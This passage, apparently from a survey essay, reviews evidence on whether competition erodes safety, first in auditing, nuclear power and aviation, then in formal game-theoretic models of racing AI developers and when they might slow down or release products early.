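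The emissions finding is therefore more secure than the ratings finding, and it involves customers who have no use for an honest result. Bank customers sometimes want the bank to be careful. *Credit Market Competition and Capital Regulation* (Allen, Carletti and Marquez, 2006) argues that when banks compete for good borrowers, the borrowers may insist that a bank lend some of its own capital, because it will then monitor them more carefully.

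In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers and the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited then cut their pollution. Whether auditors could lose work by reporting truthfully mattered more than how many auditors there were.

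### Reactors and aircraft

Competition seemed especially dangerous in nuclear power. For decades, utilities owned most American reactors, and states set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and the utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

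Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. She looked at fires, workers' radiation exposure, regulatory penalties and events that could start an accident. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors were producing more power.

The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. If electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, for example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices bore only part of that loss, but an independent owner bears all of it. Worn valves and careless operators cause shutdowns as well as accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant, can order an unsafe reactor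 to stop. Good maintenance therefore pays for itself by keeping the reactor running. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the changes raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mostly through fewer and shorter outages.

But the sales also brought many reactors under a few large owners, who could share skilled staff and lessons among their plants. It is unclear from these results alone whether safety held up because of competition or concentration.

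The cost of an outage can also discourage an owner from shutting down a plant to look for problems. In late 2001, the regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks around the top of the reactor. The owner argued for more time and kept the plant running until February 2002, bringing in money each extra week. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining of stainless steel to hold back the coolant. The plant stayed shut for about two years, so the delay was a poor bargain even for the owner.

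Airlines have a commercial reason to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive property and frighten customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. That supports the argument that firms need some profit to pay for safety, though bad management could cause both losses and crashes. The study measured profits rather than competition. After Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, the accident rate of American airlines as a whole kept falling as aircraft and air traffic control improved, though competition might have slowed the decline.

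### Competition in the laboratory

These studies all concern what competition makes profitable. Competition might also change what people consider acceptable, which an experiment can test directly. In *Competition and Moral Behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked independent research teams to design experiments on whether competition erodes moral behaviour. They picked 45 of the 95 designs at random and assigned 18,123 people to them online.

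Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied widely between designs, by about 1.6 times the typical margin of sampling error. With around 400 people in each experiment, that implies a spread of roughly 0.16 standard deviations around the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Even a perfectly run experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own. The participants also had little at stake and no business to lose, so we can infer little from the small average about how an owner facing bankruptcy would behave.

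### When competition adds to the danger

Competition did the clearest harm at the testing stations, where lenient inspections benefited customers but hurt other people. A driver who wants a certificate will look for a lenient inspector, and more stations make one easier to find. Insured depositors behave somewhat similarly when they choose the highest interest rate without asking how the bank earns it. Reactor owners, by contrast, lost money through poor maintenance, whatever their customers thought of nuclear power.

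Nineteenth-century depositors had more reason than insured ones to care about how much risk their bank took, because they could lose their savings. Yet banks still took more risk in towns that were easier for new banks to enter. Depositors could see the interest rate but not the quality of the loans, so they couldn't judge the danger beforehand, like the heater buyers in Klein and Leffler's account.

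Regulators can make up for some of this by checking the work themselves, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, or by ensuring that inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect. The experiment in Gujarat is good evidence that independent inspection works, because both groups had the same kinds of factories and were under the same law. The rest of the comparison is based on a handful of industries that differ in many other ways, and no study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is a reasonable guide to where competition is likely to be dangerous but doesn't establish a general rule.

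### Accidents too rare to count

Most of this research needs failures that happen often enough to compare, and nuclear meltdowns are too rare. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, and competition doubles it. Fifty reactors running for twenty years would have a 90% chance of avoiding a meltdown at the lower rate and an 82% chance at the higher one. Twenty years without a meltdown would therefore be almost no evidence about whether competition had doubled the danger. By the usual 95% standard, we could rule out only annual rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the lower rate.

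Researchers therefore count smaller events, as Hausman did. This works if the same carelessness causes both the small events and the disasters, but sometimes their causes differ. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Precautions that reduce such injuries, like wearing goggles and holding the handrail, don't stop a tower from overflowing with fuel, as one did at Texas City.

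Even in banking, the choice of measure may affect the answer. Havránek and Žigraiová found that studies using a yes-or-no measure of trouble, usually whether a financial crisis had occurred, gave results more favourable to competition than studies using continuous measures of banks' health. Bandaranayake and colleagues found that such explanations of the differences between studies changed with how researchers coded the data, which made them much less reliable than the overall average.

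A firm can also have different incentives to prevent common accidents and catastrophes. A reactor's owner loses money every day the reactor is down, but American law caps what the nuclear industry would have to pay for a major accident, and no owner can lose more than the company is worth. Competition can therefore make a firm better at preventing the failures that cost it money each year without giving it any stronger reason to prevent one that would destroy the company and the surrounding region. For a technology that has never caused a catastrophe, records of ordinary accidents are most useful when engineers can show that a catastrophe would begin the same way.

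## How the number of AI developers changes the risk in formal models

Because there have been no AI catastrophes to study, researchers have built models in which developers sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. In these models, two competing developers are more dangerous than one with no rivals, but the effect of adding a third varies from model to model.

### When only the winner's caution counts

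*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams then stop, so their precautions make no difference.

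A team gets 1 if its AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill counts for more when *μ* is larger. When *μ* is 10, teams usually differ in skill by several points, while a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. When *μ* is close to 0, the team that takes the fewest precautions nearly always wins.

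Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, however many teams there are. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the lower safety only does harm if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the probability of disaster is

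1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, that is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. A team with many rivals is unlikely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so it takes fewer precautions. If enmity fell to a half, two teams would take every precaution and the risk would disappear.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. The percentages below are the chances of disaster their formulas give when *e* is 1.

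| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 10 | Five teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Information raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting its precautions, like the follower that picks a risky research project. When every team's capability is known, the leader has to worry about the team just behind. At *e* = 1 that team gets nothing by losing, so it would give up almost all its safety to get in front. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it keeps its own safety level no higher than its lead in capability. If it leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

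The last row gets worse from two teams to five because extra teams bring the top two closer together on average. The middle row is the one exception. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, and it is sometimes higher when each team knows only its own capability than when teams know everyone's. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 50% if teams know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if they know everyone's.

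Armstrong and colleagues argued that a team might not know its own capability, because AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that publish test scores for their models are probably closer to the last row of the table, where adding teams always increases the danger.

### When the least careful player decides

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If it could, the danger would depend on the largest bomb anyone set off, and a second bomb of the same size would not increase it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts from this case and applies the same reasoning to AI.

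In Polborn's model, each of *N* players chooses how loosely to control its technology, on a scale from 0 to some maximum. If any player exceeds an unknown limit on that scale, a catastrophe hits all of them. Otherwise they compete for a prize in a Tullock contest, in which looser control makes a player more likely to win. The parameter *α* measures how decisive the contest is. A player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it survives but loses the contest, and *π* if it wins, so *π* is the size of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, which would make his *π* zero.

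A player that is more careful than the others gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. So all players end up with the same level of control, even if some want the prize much more than others. The remaining question is whether any player would gain by being less careful than the rest.

Suppose a player loosens its control by 1% from the common level. Its chance of winning rises by *α*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, so if everyone survives, it gains that much of *π*. But the chance of survival falls by some percentage *ε*, which Polborn calls the survival elasticity. In a catastrophe the player loses 1, plus the prize it could have expected, which is *π*/*N*. It therefore stays at the common level only if

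*ε*(1 + *π*/*N*) ≥ *πα*(*N* − 1)/*N*²

Dividing both sides by 1 + *π*/*N* gives

*ε* ≥ (*N* − 1)*πα* / [*N*(*N* + *π*)]

The right-hand side measures the players' temptation to be reckless. The larger it is, the more dangerous a further step has to be before they stop. It is zero when there is only one player, because that player already has the prize.

The temptation is *πα*/[2(2 + *π*)] with two players and 2*πα*/[3(3 + *π*)] with three. The first is larger when 3(3 + *π*) > 4(2 + *π*), which simplifies to *π* < 1. The temptation is therefore larger with two players than with three only if the prize is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. In general, going from *N* players to *N* + 1 reduces the temptation only if *π* < *N*² − *N* − 1. The table gives the temptation when *α* is 1.

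| Size of the prize (*π*) | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.533 |

Adding a third player makes a small step less likely to change who wins, which encourages restraint. It also reduces the prize each player can expect if they all survive, so each has less to lose. Polborn points out that this second effect hardly matters when the prize is small, because most of the loss comes from the catastrophe itself, which is just as bad for a player however many others die.

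Polborn claims in his abstract, without qualification, that additional players reduce recklessness, but his proof requires *π* to be no more than 1. He considers this a mild assumption. Someone whose *π* is 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and dying, which almost everyone would refuse. But a company's owners may see the catastrophe mainly as a financial loss. If their company is worth 100 and the prize is worth 1,000, their *π* is 10, and the temptation to be reckless grows as companies are added, until there are four.

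The decisiveness of the contest can matter far more than the number of players. Polborn considers a case where the chance of catastrophe rises linearly as control gets looser. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good. When *α*, which measures decisiveness, is 3, his formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4.5% with five. When *α* is 30, the figures are 42% and 32%. If *α* is high enough, all players choose the loosest possible control, however small the prize and however many of them there are.

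These results describe the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player who holds back alone can't lower the risk. As in the matching game, the number of players helps only if they settle on the safer outcome. Polborn offers some reason to think they would, since the better outcome is a natural one to coordinate on and is the only equilibrium left if the players move in turn.

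The comparison also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the players already there. The outcome depends only on the keenest player, so a keener newcomer can raise the risk considerably. If *α* is 3, adding a player with a *π* of 0.5 to two players with a *π* of 0.1 raises the chance of catastrophe from 6.7% to 22%, even though *π* is below 1 for everyone. If firms vary in how much they want to win, a larger industry is more likely to contain a very keen one.

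### When developers divide a fixed pool of resources

In Polborn's first model, the only drawback of caution is that it weakens a firm in the contest. A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), gives firms a limited budget and reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. It models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

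If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives with less safety work done, and a catastrophe is more likely. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms take more risks as they try to outpace one another.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain by achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

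Suppose two firms are each worth 100, and the first to build AGI gains another 50. Building it carries a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both firms with nothing. The winner can expect 60% of 150, or 90, which is less than the 100 it would have if neither firm built AGI. But if its rival is going to build AGI, a firm that stays out can expect only 60. A firm that races with an even chance of winning can expect 75, halfway between 90 and 60. So both firms race, even though each would prefer that neither did.

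In this example, a higher risk of catastrophe wouldn't stop the firms from racing. If the risk were 90% instead of 40%, staying out would be worth 10 and racing 12.5, so racing would still be worth a quarter more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result in a model of when to deploy AGI, where the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision. The risk cancels out only if a firm's decision to race adds little to it. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 60%, the firm would do better to stay out, because racing would be worth 50 and staying out 60.

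In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the critical number the number of firms falls. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and capability. One plausible reason they would spend more on safety is that they still expect AGI to be worth having, so they have something to protect. That would be another form of the argument from rents at stake.

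### When every developer adds to the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between frontier developers. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. The danger in this model therefore comes from developers going too fast for safety research to keep up, not from cuts to their safety budgets.

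The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. It is higher when AI is more capable and when capability is rising quickly, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months.

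A catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all of them. If there isn't one, a developer keeps a business worth *B* and may also win a prize worth *Π*. Its payoff is

exp(−*H* − *rT*)(*Πp* + *B*)

where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole race and across all developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *T* is the month in which the developer finishes, and *p* is its chance of winning. That chance depends on how far ahead of the others it finishes. Decisiveness is *κ*, set at about 0.075 a month, which means that a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

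How much a developer will slow down depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, which is how much *H* would fall if every developer finished one month later. At a value of 8.3%, a one-month delay lowers *H* by 0.083, which would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

Suppose one developer considers finishing a month earlier by itself. Getting its payoff sooner is worth *r* to it, and the better odds of winning are worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*Π*/[*N*(*Π* + *NB*)], both as a proportion of its payoff. Gan assumes that each developer carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its own speed adds only one *N*th of the value of a month. It stops speeding up when that cost matches the gain. Multiplying both by *N* gives the value that a month must reach before racing developers will accept the delay:

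*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*Π*/(*Π* + *NB*)

Gan calls this the hurdle. When *r* is 0.25% a month and the prize is worth three times *B*, each developer's hurdle rises with the number of developers.

| Developers | *Nr* | Contest part | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
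| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four developers, each already spends 95% on capability, the most it can, because 5% must go to safety. Adding a fifth developer raises the hurdle again but changes nothing else.

The figures for three developers are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which arrived at them by judgment. He also assumes that three racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability, and picks the value of *κ* that makes them do so. At that speed the value of a month is 8.3%, but *Nr* is only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the other 7.5%. The model can't show whether real developers are under that much pressure. It estimates how the risk would change with two or four developers if the starting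 assumptions were right.

Those assumptions aren't always compatible. No value of *κ* leads three developers to spend exactly 50% on capability if the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan also reports a lower case in which it is 25%. When the model is refitted to that figure, the three-developer hurdle is only 1.7%.

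Here too, decisiveness matters at least as much as the number of developers. If *κ* were half as large, three developers would face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than the 53% that two developers face at the original value. If a lottery decided which of the three won the prize, they would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

Another assumption makes extra developers look less dangerous than they might be. Each developer carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so adding a fourth makes every other developer's work less dangerous. Gan therefore tries a second version in which each developer always carries the hazard that one of three would have carried. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Four developers each go a little slower than three would. If they kept the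 same speed, the fourth would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 84%, and the slowdown offsets only part of that increase. The total risk rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculates, which run from one developer to five.

### Why the models disagree

The formulas of Polborn and Gan are closer than their conclusions. In Gan's model, *B* is what a developer keeps if it survives but loses the contest, and also what a catastrophe would take from it. The ratio *Π*/*B* is therefore the same thing as Polborn's *π*. Written that way, the contest part of the hurdle is

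*κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/(*N* + *π*)

This is *N* times Polborn's bound, with *κ* in place of *α*. The bound rises and then falls as players join, but *N* times the bound always rises.

The extra *N* comes from how one developer's choice affects the risk. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others raises the chance of catastrophe as much as if they had all gone further. In Gan's first version, a developer that speeds up alone adds only one *N*th of the risk that all the developers would add by speeding up together, so it has less reason to hold back. In the second version, each developer's contribution is fixed, so the extra *N* becomes a constant and the contest part of the hurdle changes with *N* in the same way as Polborn's bound. With a prize of 3, both the contest part and the bound are highest with three developers. The total risk still differs between the models because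 Gan adds up the hazards of all the developers, whereas Polborn counts only the worst.

Which of these is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would start. If all developers use similar methods and those methods fail beyond some level of capability, the first developer to reach that level reveals the danger for everyone, just as the first atomic bomb test showed whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A second developer at that level then adds little risk. If a catastrophe would instead come from a mistake by one company's engineers, such as a badly secured test, each additional company adds another chance of catastrophe. AI could be dangerous in both ways, but none of the four models includes both.

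The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is closer to Gan's first version. A team's carelessness causes harm only if that team wins, so each team discounts the harm by the chance that another team wins. But adding teams doesn't in itself increase the total harm, because only one AI is built.

The models also disagree partly because they treat resources differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare a few large firms with many small ones that have the same total resources, as when a company splits up or two companies merge. In Gan's model, each new developer adds its own computing power, as when a rich company from another industry starts training frontier models. A merger in the first model leaves the industry's total resources unchanged, but going from three developers to two in the second removes a third of its computing power. Even if both models show that more developers are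 dangerous, their results therefore concern different changes to the industry.

The table shows how each assumption affects the answer. The assumption of fixed resources is the weakest of the four, because changing it can slow each developer without lowering the total risk.

| Assumption | Another developer adds to the danger when | Another developer reduces the danger when |
|---|---|---|
| Whether resources are fixed | Developers split a fixed pool, which moves resources from safety to speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Newcomers bring their own resources and each carries a fixed hazard. Each developer may then slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated (Gan) |
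| Whose choice sets the risk | Each developer's speed adds only a share of the hazard (Gan), or only the winner's precautions count and no team knows its capability (Armstrong and colleagues) | The least careful developer sets the risk for all, and the prize is small (Polborn) |
| How decisive a lead is | A team can easily win by cutting its precautions (Armstrong and colleagues) | Skill usually decides the winner, and each team knows only its own (Armstrong and colleagues). If a lead is decisive enough, everyone is as reckless as possible and the number makes no difference (Polborn) |
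| How large the prize is | The prize is larger than the loss from a catastrophe and a third developer joins two (Polborn) | The prize is smaller than that loss, and the newcomer is no keener to win than the others (Polborn) |

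## When rival developers slow down without being forced

Most models of AI races let each developer choose its speed or precautions only once, so a developer can't slow down in the hope that a rival will notice and do the same. Real companies can watch one another and change their plans. Two firms that care only about profit may then slow down without a law or contract, because a disaster would ruin them both.

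### Keeping capability level with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the frontier is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove that danger until the threshold has caught up.

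A firm's profit grows at rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* when its rival does. If both firms race, developing at full speed, profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, letting capability grow only as fast as the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but nothing can go wrong.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, discount the future at a rate *r*, and face a constant hazard *λ* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. For each £1 a year that a firm earns now, its future profits are worth

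1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace, and

1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the other, which simplifies to

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.10, pacing lowers profit growth by five percentage points a year, so both firms are better off pacing if the hazard is at least 5% a year.

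### Three ranges of danger

Both firms may prefer to pace and still end up racing, so Fudenberg and Koh work out separately which choices are equilibria. They find two cutoffs: the lower is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), as just derived, and the upper is (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.20, the cutoffs are 5% and 15%. The table gives a firm's value in years of its current profit, with a discount rate of 15%.

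| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 8% a year | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 10 | 4 | Pacing |

At 2%, neither firm would keep a promise to pace. A firm that races can't fall behind, so it gets at least 14.3 whatever its rival does. Both firms do better when both race than when both pace, so they aren't being compelled, though it looks that way. Only outsiders would want a rule against racing.

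At a hazard of 8%, the firms are in the matching game. If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm level with it can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier. A firm that is ahead could reduce the danger for a while even then, but a year at half speed would cost it about 15% of its later profits and avoid a hazard of only 8%. So each firm races if it expects the other to race, but if each expects the other to pace, both pace and are better off than if both raced.

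At 20%, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so the firms can't both plan to race in every situation. Slowing down resembles restraint, though only a firm that is ahead can make things safer by itself.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, they would fall to 2.5% and 7.5%, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Money spent on safety research can therefore make firms more willing to pace, in addition to making AI safer directly.

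Pacing can last without anyone enforcing it. In one equilibrium, a leader keeps to the threshold while its rival catches up, and then both pace. In another, both firms pace until one speeds up, and then both race forever. The threat of racing forever is credible when the hazard is 8%, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

The starting point also matters, because if the frontier is already above the threshold, firms that pause remain in danger until safety catches up. By the paper's formulas, two level firms facing a hazard of 8% would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 2.3 years, and would otherwise race. The most profitable form of cooperation is also not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by both staying within it, and the 8% example meets the conditions for this.

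### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies usually have more capable systems in the laboratory than on the market. In an extension of the model, rivals see a firm's progress only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the new system. A firm could then race in secret during the lag and build a lead that its rival would never close.

With the same numbers, the paper's formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about one year if the hazard is 6%, and about three years if it is 8%. With a longer lag, both firms would still be better off pacing, but each would gain by secretly speeding up. They would then be under compulsion, as the two mills were when a rival was slow to notice the smoke.

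Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Their extension assumes a system is harmless until its owner deploys it, so it leaves out accidents inside the laboratory. The risk of such accidents would be another reason to have evaluators there.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, considers firms that develop at full speed until they stop, and that can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier goes at least as far as a monopolist (a firm whose rival never started developing) would take it, and no further than a calculable limit.

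The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it were level with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop, because the danger of going on outweighs the profit from pulling ahead. In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a prize according to their lead, and the prize grows as they develop. Continuing to develop raises a firm's profits at a yearly rate of 0.3 through the bigger prize and 0.5 through a bigger share, or 0.8 in all. If the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4, it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years, which is the upper limit. A monopolist would have stopped after about 1.9 years. If shares depended twice as strongly on the lead, the upper limit would be about 4.7 years, so the limit again allows more danger when the contest is more decisive.

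The proof works backwards. Suppose one firm has stopped for good at the limit. By the definition of the limit, the other firm then does best to stop as well. A firm considering stopping there therefore knows that its rival will follow at once. If it went on instead, the best it could hope for is that its rival stayed where it was, and even that would not be worth the danger. So neither firm goes past the limit.

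The lower limit holds because the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would have. The paper assumes that a firm's progress raises its profits by at least as large a percentage when its rival is more advanced.

This argument depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might prolong the race past the limit or end it earlier. They also consider a hazard that persists after every firm has stopped. In that case, a firm stops because the hazard is growing, so a severe but steady hazard doesn't stop the race.

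### Delay and distrust

A firm that stops alone loses ground, and the danger continues, until its rival learns that it has stopped. In another example from the paper, racing brings disaster after one year on average, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Each firm is worth ten years of current profit if both stop now and 1.2 years if both race forever. Yet racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. This threshold is (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*), so it is lower for a less dangerous technology. It would be seven years if the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1.

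With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second keeps a small lead. They may therefore hold out for a while, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as news gets faster.

Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is willing to stop with a probability of about 8%, and will otherwise race whatever happens. The table gives the average value of four courses of action, in years of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

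| What the firm does | News takes 3 years | 2 years | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now, when a willing rival would also stop now | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Waits for proof that a willing rival has stopped now | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| Stops now, when a willing rival would stop only on hearing of it | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Races forever, as its rival does | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When news takes three years to arrive, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so two willing firms can stop together (1.51 against 1.46). They may also both race, since neither wants to stop first (0.89 against 1.18). When news takes two years, waiting for proof is the better choice. Each firm wants the other to stop first, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first still leaves a firm worse off, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even though both firms have better information than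 in the three-year case.

With a six-month delay in news, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to make stopping worthwhile (1.20 against 1.18). But the improvement is slight. Under the paper's bound, two willing firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%, or up to 30% if news were instant. If each firm thought there was a 50% chance that the other was willing, the bound would be below 1% even with the six-month delay. In this example, raising trust lowers the bound far more than speeding up the news does.

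### Releasing too early and waiting for a rival to try

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release of a finished product rather than the speed of research. Two firms each have an AI product that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it privately and decide in the next period whether to release it. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes an accident, and its maker pays part of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

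Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an accident costs its maker 1, and tests find every flaw. Releasing a product untested loses 0.10 on average in the first period and teaches the firm nothing it couldn't have learned from a test, so the two firms together would do best to wait. But a firm that releases early gains a larger share of the next period's market if both products turn out to be safe. For that advantage, it accepts an expected loss of 0.10 if its rival waits, but only 0.05 if its rival also releases, because the two then share the market and the loss.

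The gain from entering the market early depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps and how similar the products are. If the products' flaws are unrelated, there is a 20% chance that both products are safe. If they share all their flaws, the chance is 45%, so a firm is more likely to face a competitor later and has more to gain by entering first.

| Share kept by the first firm | Unrelated products | Products with the same flaws |
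|---|---|---|
| 70% | Gain of 0.04, so both wait (restraint) | Gain of 0.09, so both wait or both release (matching) |
| 80% | Gain of 0.06, so both wait or both release (matching) | Gain of 0.135, so both release (compulsion) |

Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both firms release early even though their combined earnings would be higher if they waited. They say fear of missing out drives the race in cases where each firm releases early only if it expects the other to.

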